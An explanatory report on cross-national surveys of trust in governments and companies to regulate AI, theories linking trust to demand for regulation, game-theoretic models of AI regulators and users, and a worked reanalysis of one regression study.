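Pew's survey also found that in 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of those who were mainly excited trusted their country to do this, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Confidence in the rules may make people more relaxed about AI, or people who are optimistic in general may expect both AI and its regulators to do well. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

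### Governments and companies in the same survey

Unlike Pew's survey, the AI Monitor from the market research firm Ipsos (2025) asked about companies as well as governments. In March and April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries both whether they agreed that they trust their government "to regulate AI responsibly" and whether they agreed that they trust that companies using AI will "protect my personal data".

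| Share who agree | Government to regulate AI | Companies to protect data | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 81% | 64% | +17 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 72% | +4 |
| India | 65% | 66% | −1 |
| Argentina | 61% | 47% | +14 |
| Switzerland | 55% | 41% | +14 |
| 30-country average | 54% | 48% | +6 |
| Germany | 49% | 41% | +8 |
| Sweden | 46% | 29% | +17 |
| France | 42% | 31% | +11 |
| Great Britain | 39% | 33% | +6 |
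| Hungary | 33% | 55% | −22 |
| Japan | 32% | 31% | +1 |
| United States | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Trust in the government was higher than trust in companies in 23 of the 30 countries. Companies were trusted more in Hungary, South Africa, Italy, the United States and India, and the two were level in Thailand and Peru. Differences of one or two points, like the one in the United States, could easily be due to chance in samples of 500 to 1,000 people.

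The two statements describe different jobs, so these figures do not show that people trust governments more than they trust AI companies. Ipsos presents the company result under a heading about "companies developing AI", but the company statement was about companies that use AI, including banks, supermarkets and airlines. A Swede who expects hackers to steal her data from her supermarket may have no opinion about how responsibly OpenAI trains its models.

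In countries where more people trust companies, more people also tend to trust the government. The correlation between the two answers across the 30 countries is 0.80. In Canada, Great Britain, Japan and the United States, no more than 40% of people trusted companies, and no more than 40% trusted the government.

### Is it AI that people doubt, or government?

The OECD's survey asks about several government tasks in one questionnaire, so it can show whether people are especially doubtful about technology. The latest round covered 33 member countries and five applying to join. The national samples are fairly large. For example, 2,004 New Zealanders took part between September and November 2025, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*.

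OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average, 42% of people in member countries thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. That is close to the 40% who trust their national government in general. It is also in the middle of the range the OECD found for other tasks: 51% expected public institutions to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, 41% expected proper support in an economic crisis, and 34% thought the government balanced the interests of current and future generations. People in these countries seem to view regulating AI much as they view other difficult government tasks.

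National figures ranged from 60% in Switzerland to 26% in Latvia. South Korea's figure rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, the largest increase in the survey. The share of Koreans who thought government decisions draw on evidence rose by 11 points over the same period, so the improvement was not specific to technology. South Korea elected a new president in June 2025, which may partly explain the increases.

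The United States did not take part in the OECD survey. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports a separate American poll from spring 2026, which used the OECD's question about trust in the national government. In that poll, 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, which would place the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia. The OECD survey covers public institutions, so it can't be used to compare trust in governments with trust in companies.

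### Why Pew and Ipsos rank countries differently

In early 2025, Pew and Ipsos both asked about trust in regulation of AI. 21 countries were in both surveys, and for many of them the two results are far apart.

| | Pew: own country, "effectively" | Ipsos: government, "responsibly" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Spain | 55% | 55% |
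| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| India | 89% | 65% |

Trust levels in the Pew and Ipsos surveys have a correlation of only about 0.3 across the 21 countries, which suggests that the two surveys do not measure the same thing well. Canada is well above Argentina in Pew's survey and well below it in Ipsos's. Differences of more than 20 points are too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

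Wording may explain some of the disagreement. Pew's warmer phrase, "own country", could be why its figures are higher than Ipsos's in Hungary, Canada and Germany. It cannot explain Argentina or Mexico, where Ipsos found much more trust when it asked about the "government". The survey methods also differed. Ipsos worked almost entirely online, while Pew telephoned people in most of the richer countries and interviewed them in person in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and several others. Ipsos describes its Mexican sample as more urban, educated or affluent than the population, but its Argentine sample as representative, and Argentina has the largest gap between the two surveys.

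A country's exact rank in either the Ipsos or the Pew survey means little. Stanford HAI highlights the United States as having the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI. It did rank lowest of the 30 countries in Ipsos's survey, but five of the 25 in Pew's had lower trust. Both surveys found fairly high trust in India and Indonesia and fairly low trust in Japan and the United States, so that pattern is more reliable.

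### What high trust can mean

The eight countries with the highest trust in government in Ipsos's survey were Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Chile, Mexico, Colombia and India. Ipsos says its samples in all eight leave out much of the population. The Indian sample was urban, and the other seven came from what it calls the more "connected" part of society. Trust in government averaged 63% across all the countries with such limited samples, excluding India, compared with 46% across the 17 countries whose samples Ipsos considers representative.

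This bias seems to raise measured trust in some countries and lower it in others, so readers cannot correct for it just by marking down the high figures. The OECD does find lower trust in government among people with little formal education. However, Pew's national samples produced lower trust than Ipsos's urban ones in Mexico and Brazil, and higher trust in India, Turkey and South Africa.

The same difficulty affects the largest of these studies, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and use AI much more than people in advanced ones. The survey's measures of trust include whether people would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it, which is trust in the technology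 rather than in whoever makes or regulates it. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This adjustment helps, but it cannot supply the views of rural people who are never online, which may differ from those of equally educated people in cities.

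Support for regulating AI is widespread even in emerging economies, where people are enthusiastic about the technology. In almost all 47 countries, a majority endorsed each form of regulation the Melbourne researchers asked about, and 87% of people overall wanted laws against misinformation made with AI.

Another problem is that some people agree with most statements in a poll. This can affect Ipsos's results because Ipsos asks respondents to agree or disagree with every statement. In India, 65% said that AI products excite them, 65% that these products make them nervous, 65% that they trust the government to regulate AI, and 66% that they trust companies with their data. In Japan, fewer people agreed with each statement, with 46% excited, 29% nervous, and about a third trusting the government or companies.

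Habitual agreement cannot be the whole explanation. Indonesians were among the most trusting, but only 43% agreed that they were nervous, which was below average. Indians' trust also varied widely by regulator in Pew's survey, from 89% for India to 27% for China. Indians' high trust in their own government is probably real, though its exact level is uncertain.

The effect of fear on survey answers is harder to detect. People who suspect that the authorities could learn their answers have a reason to express trust they do not feel, particularly to an interviewer at their door. Singapore, Thailand and Turkey all restrict political speech more than most countries in Ipsos's ranking. Singapore and Thailand are near the top, but only 48% of respondents in Turkey trusted the government on AI. Trust in Singapore's government could also be sincere, since it has a reputation for competence. Poushter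 and colleagues note that in a handful of countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer the question about regulating AI. They may have been cautious or less interested.

Researchers can work around this fear with a list experiment. They give half of a sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Each person reports only how many statements she agrees with, so nobody can tell whether she agrees with the sensitive one. If the two groups average 2.1 and 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Pew and Ipsos both asked their questions directly, so neither survey shows how much of the trust reported in any country is insincere.

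Neither set of results on trust in one's own government includes China. Stanford HAI obtained Chinese figures from Ipsos on other topics, including excitement about AI, but its chart of trust in government omits China.

### Low trust and nervousness about AI

Ipsos suggested that Americans' low trust in regulation "could certainly account for some" of their nervousness about AI. In the United States, 31% trust the government and 64% are nervous about AI. Australia, Canada, Great Britain and Ireland also fit this explanation, with trust below the international average and nervousness above it.

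Most other countries do not fit this pattern. Trust in Japan is 32%, almost the same as in the United States, but only 29% of people are nervous, the lowest share in the survey. In Singapore and Chile, trust is high, but about six in ten people are nervous. Across all 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness is 0.04, which is practically zero. Without Japan, the most extreme case, it is about −0.15, which could easily arise by chance with so few countries. A year later, Ipsos called the United States an outlier for its combination of low trust and high nervousness.

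Trust is much more closely correlated with excitement (0.71) than with nervousness. A habit of agreeing could partly explain both results. If people in some countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement, those countries will score higher on trust, excitement and nervousness. That would strengthen the correlation between trust and excitement and hide any tendency for trusting countries to be less nervous.

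Pew's question avoids the problem because people must say whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share who are mainly concerned tends to be smaller where people have more trust in their own country (a correlation of −0.51). But much of this correlation depends on two extreme cases: India, where trust is high and concern is low, and Greece, where trust is low and concern is high. Without them the correlation is −0.35, which could be chance with only 23 countries.

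Even a strong correlation would not show what causes it. Ipsos favors an economic explanation for differences in enthusiasm about AI. The most excited countries tend to be those where most people expect AI to help the national economy. People who expect growth may well view their government more favorably too.

### Why countries are a poor guide to people

A pattern between countries may be absent, or even reversed, among the people within each country. In Pew's survey, Australians were more worried about AI than the Japanese and also more trusting of their country to regulate it. Yet within each of these countries, people who were more worried about AI were less trusting of their country to regulate it.

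| Trust own country to regulate AI | Australia | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 55% | 32% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 73% | 42% |
| More excited than concerned | 81% | 52% |
| Everyone | 65% | 41% |
| Share who are mainly concerned | 49% | 28% |

Australians who are worried about AI are slightly more likely to trust their country on it than Japanese people who are excited about AI are to trust theirs. Something other than feelings about AI must therefore help explain the difference in trust, such as the two countries' politics, people's experience of government or the way they answer surveys.

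Those feelings contribute little to the difference in trust between Japan and Australia. If Japan had Australia's mix of 49% concerned, 38% equally balanced and 13% excited, and the trust of each Japanese group stayed the same, Japanese trust would be 0.49 × 32 + 0.38 × 42 + 0.13 × 52 ≈ 38%. That is about two points lower than the same sum gives with Japan's own mix, but trust is actually 24 points higher in Australia than in Japan.

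Similarly, the OECD survey found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic than low-trust ones. By contrast, thinking that government decisions draw on evidence has a correlation of 0.77 across countries with thinking that public services adapt to changing needs, but the OECD found a weaker link across individuals.

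For the same reason, low trust and high nervousness in the United States do not show that the Americans who distrust the government are the nervous ones. A ranking of countries also cannot show whether a person who loses trust in the government will want more or less regulation of AI. Answering that requires data on individuals and an explanation of why distrust would increase or reduce their support for regulation.

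## Theories of how trust affects the demand for regulation

Researchers have proposed two theories of how losing trust in the government affects people's demand for AI regulation, and they make opposite predictions. In one, people want less regulation because they no longer expect the rules to work. In the other, they want as much as before, or more, because they think companies would behave even worse without rules.

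In the trusted-enforcer theory, people support rules when they trust the government that will enforce them. In the distrusted-business theory, people who distrust businesses demand rules even from a government they think governs badly. Suppose a woman lives downstream from a chemical plant and believes the local inspectors take bribes. The trusted-enforcer theory predicts that she will oppose a new permit system because she expects it to cost money and change nothing. The distrusted-business theory predicts that she will support it because she expects even corrupt inspectors to stop some of the dumping.

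The trusted-enforcer theory predicts that people who trust the government are more likely to want regulation than people who don't. This can be true even though most Americans distrust the government on AI and want more regulation. Suppose that a quarter of the population trusts the government, and that 80% of them want more regulation, compared with 62% of everyone else. Then 66.5% of the population would want more regulation (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 62), including most of the people who don't trust the government.

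### Trust as a shortcut

Few voters have time to study a bill, so many judge it by whether they trust the people who would carry it out. Political scientists call this using trust as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) describes two refinements of this idea: trust should matter most when a policy would cost people money or go against their ideology, and when they care about the issue. A conservative who dislikes big government might need to trust a new agency before supporting it, while a progressive who already wants the agency can support it without much trust.

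The refinement about cost matters for AI because companies would bear the most visible costs of regulation. If most voters think the rules will cost them nothing, their trust in the government may have little effect on whether they support the rules.

### How distrust of business creates demand for regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a three-stage model to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention.

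Families first choose whether to raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Each person then learns how much she could produce as an entrepreneur, an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uncivic entrepreneur also harms society, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. This harm, *e*, is greater than 1, so it exceeds anything she could produce. A civic entrepreneur does no harm and produces very slightly more. People who don't become entrepreneurs do routine work, which counts as producing zero.

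Next, people vote on whether to regulate entry into business. The model assumes that they choose whichever option leaves society better off.

If they choose regulation, officials decide who may open a business. The officials come from the same population, so an uncivic society has uncivic officials. Civic officials refuse everyone, because they cannot tell which applicants are civic and fear the harm that uncivic ones would do. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe *b*, which civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay. An uncivic entrepreneur pays only if she would produce more than *b*, so a share 1 − *b* of them pay. An official earns an average of *b*(1 − *b*) from each uncivic applicant, which is highest when *b* is 1/2.

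Let α be the share of people who are civic. Leaving out the tiny bonus for civic entrepreneurs, society's output minus the harm is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − *e*)

Without regulation, everyone becomes an entrepreneur and produces 1/2 on average, and the uncivic ones do harm. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic entrepreneur meets an uncivic official, which has a probability of (1 − α)². Half of these entrepreneurs pay the bribe, and those who pay produce 3/4 on average. If *e* is 1.5, the formulas give these results:

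| Share who are civic | Without regulation | With regulation | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | No regulation |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.015 | No regulation |
| 40% | −0.40 | −0.135 | Regulation |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.375 | Regulation |

In the model, voters switch to regulation when fewer than about 63% of people are civic. They choose it even though they know that officials take bribes, because unregulated business would do more damage. In a completely uncivic society, they would want even more control, because a total ban on private business would reduce the loss from 0.375 to zero.

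The vote then affects whether people want to be civic. Suppose that 40% are civic and entry is regulated. A civic person earns nothing from business or bribes and suffers her share of the harm, so her payoff is −0.27. An uncivic person suffers the same harm but gains an average of 0.075 from business and 0.15 from bribes, so her payoff is −0.045. Because the uncivic payoff is higher, more people become uncivic until everyone is. If 80% are civic and entry is free, there are no bribes and civic entrepreneurs earn slightly more than uncivic ones, so everyone becomes civic.

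A society ends up either with trust and no regulation or with distrust, corruption and heavy regulation. Both outcomes are stable because a few people who changed their behaviour would do better by changing back.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they made extremely strong assumptions. In their model, officials are no more honest than anyone else and cannot tell a safe business from a harmful one. An AI regulator that could test AI systems and recruit honest staff would do better than those officials.

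### Evidence from 57 countries

Aghion and colleagues compared distrust and regulation in up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who say that you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps it takes to open a business legally. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps. Among countries with similar income, education and population, those where distrust is 10 percentage points higher require about 15% more steps. Among poor countries alone, the link does not hold.

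Comparisons of people within the same country are more relevant to the question about AI. Aghion and colleagues asked how much people wanted the government to take more responsibility, on a ten-point scale, and found that those who distrusted major companies scored about 0.20 points higher. People who distrusted civil servants scored only 0.03 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were eight percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and those who distrusted the government were three points more likely.

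The distrusted-business theory predicts this, since distrust of officials did not reduce the demand for government. But the effects are small, and the ten-point question was whether people should provide for themselves or the government should provide for them, which concerns welfare more than regulation. Charron, Harring and Lapuente (2021), in *Trust, regulation, and redistribution*, argue that distrust raises the demand for regulation but lowers the demand for redistribution. If so, evidence about welfare spending is a poor guide to opinions about AI rules.

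### Does distrust cause regulation, or regulation distrust?

The main objection to the cross-country evidence is that regulation and trust may each cause the other. Someone who has to bribe an official for a permit may well become less trusting. Aghion and colleagues included this two-way effect in their model but had difficulty testing it. To test it, economists would usually look for something that changed regulation without directly affecting trust. A country's inherited legal system may not be suitable, because the colonisers who brought it probably brought their beliefs about trust as well.

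*Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) makes a stronger version of this criticism, that the evidence consists purely of correlations across countries in a single period. That is not quite fair, because Aghion and colleagues also studied changes after communism fell. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more in formerly communist countries than in the OECD countries. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose more, but those differences could be due to chance. Incomes, jobs and politics all changed in the same decade, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

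Pinotti (2012) argues in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* that distrust raises demand for regulation mainly because people are concerned about how businesses behave. Countries with more regulation also have more unofficial economic activity and more harm to third parties, which makes regulation look damaging. But low trust may lead to both the regulation and the harm, and when Pinotti accounted for differences in trust, regulation was no longer associated with worse outcomes. In a working paper, he concluded that cultural differences explain a large part of the harm that earlier studies had attributed to regulation. If he is right, people who demand regulation because they distrust business are often responding to a real problem.

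People who distrust others tend to distrust both companies and the state. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to stronger support for government intervention?*, analysed surveys of at least 100,000 people in 37 countries. They found that the effect of general distrust on support for intervention depends on people's confidence in the state and in companies. In the theoretical model of Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2008), regulation takes the place of trust in some markets and supports it in others. A survey about AI therefore needs separate questions about trust in the government and in AI companies, because a question about trust in general could mix two opposite effects.

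### Environmental taxes, bans and nuclear power

Researchers have tested the trusted-enforcer theory most thoroughly on environmental policy. Devine combined 61 studies of political trust and found an average partial correlation of 0.09 between trust and support for environmental policy (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.15). A partial correlation measures how strongly two things are related when other measured characteristics are held equal. Squaring 0.09 gives about 0.008, so trust accounts for less than 1% of the variation in support that those characteristics leave unexplained.

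Devine notes that the true link may be weaker, because journals are more likely to publish large effects. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who like a government's policies may come to trust it more.

He found little difference between trust in parliament, in the government and in politicians. But studies of climate taxes and laws suggest that trust in the bodies that carry out a policy, such as the courts and the civil service, matters more than trust in politicians. If the same is true of AI, people's support for regulation may depend more on their trust in a specialised regulator than on their trust in the president.

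Trust can be weakly linked to support for regulation on average but more strongly linked to support for policies that cost people money. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries in which three-quarters of people believed that climate change is real and dangerous, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. The researchers concluded that political distrust was a more serious barrier to climate action than climate change denial.

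Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, asked 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 policies, and randomly varied whether the description of a policy emphasised its costs. For most policies, emphasising the costs lowered support by at least half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The drop was larger among people who distrusted politicians. This is good evidence that distrustful people react more strongly to costs, but it does not show that distrust causes the stronger reaction.

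Regulations were generally the most popular policies and taxes the least popular, with bans and subsidies in between. However, a ban on fossil-fuel cars was very unpopular, while a tax on imports made in polluting ways was fairly acceptable, perhaps because importers pay it. Safety rules for AI companies also fall on businesses first, so trust in the government may matter less for these rules than for fuel taxes, at least until voters notice higher prices or delayed products.

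New nuclear power stations were the least popular policy, and people who trusted politicians supported them less than people who did not. Fairbrother and colleagues had no obvious explanation for this. The finding is a reason not to assume that trust in politicians makes people more willing to accept a risky technology.

Devine's review and the European experiment both examined trust in politicians and public institutions. Neither measured trust in the energy industry, so they test the trusted-enforcer theory but not the distrusted-business theory.

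### AI regulation as a game

Opinion research treats trust as a possible cause of support for regulation. Game theorists have instead asked what kind of trust makes regulation work once it exists. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, who decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system; developers, who decide whether to pay for safety; and regulators, who decide whether to pay for proper enforcement. Members of each group copy whoever in it is doing better, so the model doesn't require anyone to be fully rational.

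In one set of simulations, developers and regulators each gained 4 when a user adopted AI. Safety cost a developer 0.5, and a fine cost 1.5. Enforcement cost a regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 to punish an unsafe developer. If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, the payoffs are:

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe developer | Developer 3.5, regulator 3.5 | Developer 3.5, regulator 4 |
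| Unsafe developer | Developer 2.5, regulator 3 | Developer 4, regulator 4 |

The regulator always does better by not enforcing. Without enforcement, a developer earns 4 from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI, so developers stop building safe AI. A larger fine would not help, because the regulator would not impose it. Users eventually stop using unsafe AI if it does them more harm than good, but keep using it if it still has some value to them.

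The result changes if users know the regulator's record and adopt AI only when the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that does nothing then earns nothing, while one that oversees a safe developer earns 3.5. Safe development persists under two conditions:

- The fine, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, must be larger than the cost of safety. With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, the two shares multiplied together must exceed 1/3.
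- The regulator's gain from adoption, multiplied by the share of users willing to adopt, must be larger than the cost of enforcement. With a gain of 4 and a cost of 0.5, more than 12.5% of users must be willing to adopt.

The second condition assumes that all developers are already safe. Blanket distrust can cause failure under this condition, because enforcement isn't worthwhile if hardly anyone is willing to adopt AI even under a good regulator.

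Conditional trust does not make enforcement work when it costs regulators too much. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost to 5, more than the regulator could gain, safe development never became established for systems that harm users when unsafe. They also tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. This worked only in part, because once developers became safe, regulators had nobody to catch, so enforcement lapsed and unsafe development returned.

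The model's regulator depends on adoption for its income. This might fit a private auditor, but a public agency usually gets its budget from a legislature. The model also treats trust and adoption as the same thing, but Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose while trust in AI brands fell. People who keep using AI whatever they think of its regulation put no pressure on the regulator, even if they tell pollsters they distrust it.

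### Who checks, and at what cost

Users can respond to a regulator's record only if someone tells them about it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model, who can either investigate or guess. Investigating is never worthwhile if users ignore their advice. If users follow it, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than *p*(*g* + *l*), where *p* is the probability that a guess is wrong, *g* is the reputation gained by being right and *l* is the reputation lost by being wrong. For example, if half of all guesses are wrong and *g* and *l* are both 1, a commentator will spend up to 1 on an investigation.

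Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which models play users, developers and regulators. Language models' choices are weak evidence of what people would do.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates trust from adoption by defining trust as checking less often. In its model, users deal with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to check whether its product is safe. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. With a fine of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check. Users who check abandon an unsafe product after the first round, so it earns an average of 0.39 per round from them over the ten rounds.

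If everyone adopts at first and a share *s* of users check, unsafe development earns less than safe development when 3.9(1 − *s*) + 0.39*s* < 3.5, so *s* must be above about 11%. A small group of users who check can therefore protect everyone else, even when the fine is too low to deter anyone.

The difficulty is that users have to keep checking developers. In simulations with a weak fine for unsafe development, developers became safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, users checked less once developers were safe, some developers became unsafe again, and the cycle repeated. When the reduction was 1, most users eventually abandoned AI and developers remained unsafe. Bashir and colleagues found that safe AI with universal adoption was stable only if the penalty for unsafe development was higher than the extra cost of safety.

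In these models, a wary public helps regulation as long as regulators can earn its trust. Most polls cannot show whether they can, because the polls measure how much people trust a regulator but not what would change their minds.

### What the theories predict for a survey about AI

People who trust the government also tend to trust companies, so a regression on AI survey data has to include both kinds of trust to test the theories fairly. The games show what kind of trust would keep AI safe, but they don't predict that people have it. The last row of the table shows what a survey should find if they do.

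| Theory | Effect of trust in the government | Effect of distrust of AI companies | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted enforcer | More support for regulation, especially for rules that cost the respondent something | No clear prediction | Trust makes no difference, even for costly rules |
| Distrusted business | Little or no increase in support | More support for regulation, even among people who distrust the government | People who distrust companies want no more regulation than others |
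| Conditional trust | Depends on whether people think the regulator enforces the rules | More demand for ways to check companies, such as published safety tests | News of good or bad enforcement does not change trust |

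## Statistical studies of whether trust predicts support for regulation

Bullock and colleagues asked 1,099 Americans how much they trust governments, AI companies and AI systems, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they support slowing it down or banning parts of it. This let them test the trusted-enforcer and distrusted-business theories together. In their main analysis, which holds other attitudes and characteristics equal, support for a slowdown rises with trust in governments and falls with trust in AI companies. The finding about governments is weaker, because it depends on which questions count as measuring trust and which other attitudes are held equal. In a larger survey in seven countries, neither kind of trust was clearly linked to agreeing that AI requires regulation.

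### What the survey measured

Bullock and colleagues ran the survey between May and July 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Each of their six scales runs from 1 to 7 and is the average of the answers to several questions. The numbers in brackets in the table are the average answers to each question.

| Scale | Questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government | Trust governments as a part of AI systems (3.09); governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively (4.79); governments have the power to regulate AI development (4.84) | 4.24 |
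| Trust in AI companies | Trust companies as a part of AI systems (3.42); creators of language models put safety over profits (3.19); creators can control all versions of an AI | 3.34 |
| Trust in AI systems | Trust chatbots (3.75), language models (3.99), robots (3.74), game-playing AI (4.15) | 3.91 |
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86); AI may harm me (4.39), people in the USA (4.94), future generations (5.07) | 4.56 |
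| Support for a slowdown | Support public campaigns to slow AI development (4.88); support government regulation that slows it (4.90); oppose such regulation (3.40, reversed before averaging) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Ban AI that is smarter than humans (4.66); ban data centres large enough to train it (4.64); ban the development of sentient AI (4.82) | 4.71 |

Three of the trust questions offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure", which were scored as 7, 1 and 4. The published average for the question about creators' control is 4.84, the same as for the question about governments' power to regulate. The first 4.84 is probably a copying error, because the company scale's average of 3.34 is possible only if the creators' control question averaged about 3.4.

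Both outcome scales measure support for restraint, so someone who wants companies to write safety plans and report incidents, but doesn't want any delay, could score low on both.

### Three models

Bullock and colleagues built their regression in steps. The baseline model contained age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI. These explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% of the variation in support for bans. The trust model added the three kinds of trust, and the full model added perceived risk. The table shows the standardised coefficients.

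| | Slowdown, trust model | Slowdown, full model | Bans, trust model | Bans, full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

In the trust model, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI companies is associated with about 0.42 points less support for a slowdown. The same increase in trust in AI systems is associated with about 0.58 points less support, while the same increase in trust in government is associated with about 0.36 points more.

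Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. It alone explains 36% of the variation in support for a slowdown (the square of its correlation, 0.60), more than trust and demographics explain together. Adding trust and demographics raises the total to 46%. For bans, perceived risk alone explains 41%, and adding the other variables raises that by only about five points.

Comparing trust with perceived risk as predictors somewhat favors perceived risk. A person who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction is already close to wanting it slowed down, whereas trust in a company is less directly tied to any policy. The habit of agreeing with survey statements may also strengthen the link between perceived risk and support for bans, since respondents express both by agreeing. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single common factor might explain all the answers. It accounted for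 37% of the variation, below the usual warning level of 50%, though they call such checks suggestive, not definitive.

Adding perceived risk to the model roughly halves the coefficient for trust in companies, from −0.27 to −0.14. This could happen for two reasons. Someone who trusts OpenAI may therefore think AI is safe and see no need to slow it down. If trust affects opinion through perceived risk in this way, −0.27 is the better estimate of its whole effect. Alternatively, someone might read about AI disasters and become frightened, and that fear might lead them both to distrust the companies and to support a slowdown. In that case, −0.14 is closer to the truth. Bullock and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for bans, where the coefficient for companies disappears, but their survey data cannot show which is correct.

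### How a negative correlation becomes a positive coefficient

Americans who trusted governments more tended to be less supportive of a slowdown. The correlation between support and the single question about trust in governments is −0.28. But when Bullock and colleagues replaced the three-question scale in the trust model with that question, the question's coefficient was +0.09.

Both numbers can be right because people who trust one institution tend to trust the others. These are the published correlations:

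| | AI companies | AI systems | Support for a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments (single question) | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| AI companies | | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| AI systems | | | −0.46 |

They are enough to work out the regression by hand, leaving aside demographics. Let *g*, *c* and *a* be the standardised coefficients for trust in governments, companies and AI systems. The correlation of each kind of trust with support for a slowdown equals its own coefficient plus the other two coefficients, each multiplied by the overlap between the two kinds of trust:

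- *g* + 0.68*c* + 0.62*a* = −0.28
- 0.68*g* + *c* + 0.67*a* = −0.41
- 0.62*g* + 0.67*c* + *a* = −0.46

The first equation gives *g* = −0.28 − 0.68*c* − 0.62*a*. Substituting this into the other two leaves:

- 0.538*c* + 0.248*a* = −0.220
- 0.248*c* + 0.616*a* = −0.286

The solution is *c* ≈ −0.24 and *a* ≈ −0.37, so *g* ≈ −0.28 + 0.16 + 0.23 = +0.11. The published coefficients, which also adjust for demographics, are −0.21 for *c*, −0.38 for *a* and +0.09 for *g*.

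The negative correlation arises because people who trust governments more also tend to trust companies and AI systems more. In the same results, someone who is one standard deviation above average in trust in governments is, on average, 0.68 standard deviations above average in trust in companies and 0.62 above average in trust in AI systems.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
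| Trust in governments itself | | +0.11 |
| Trust in companies that goes with it | 0.68 × −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI systems that goes with it | 0.62 × −0.37 | −0.23 |
| Correlation with support for a slowdown | | −0.28 |

Statisticians call this suppression, which occurs when a predictor's overlap with other predictors hides, or in this case reverses, its own link with the outcome. If two people both think that AI companies are reckless and chatbots unreliable, but only one trusts the government, the regression predicts that the one who does will be slightly more supportive of a slowdown. In general, though, people who trust the government probably also trust the companies and their chatbots, and so see less to worry about.

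A campaigner looking for supporters of a slowdown should expect to find more of them among people who distrust the government. Someone who wants to know whether improving the government's reputation would raise support needs the coefficient, and would have to assume that it measures a causal effect and that trust in companies and AI would not change.

The positive coefficient is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.17. It implies that a person who trusts governments very much would score only about half a point higher on the seven-point slowdown scale than one who doesn't trust them at all. As a partial correlation it is about 0.07, close to the average of 0.09 that Devine found for trust and environmental policy. It also depends on a large overlap between the kinds of trust. If trust in governments had correlated at about 0.54 with each of the other two kinds,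 instead of 0.68 and 0.62, the hand calculation would have given zero.

Part of that overlap may come from the questionnaire, which had respondents rate governments and companies in the same format, as "parts" of AI systems. When rating governments, some respondents may have been thinking of the police using facial recognition rather than of a regulator. If so, their answers partly measured trust in AI.

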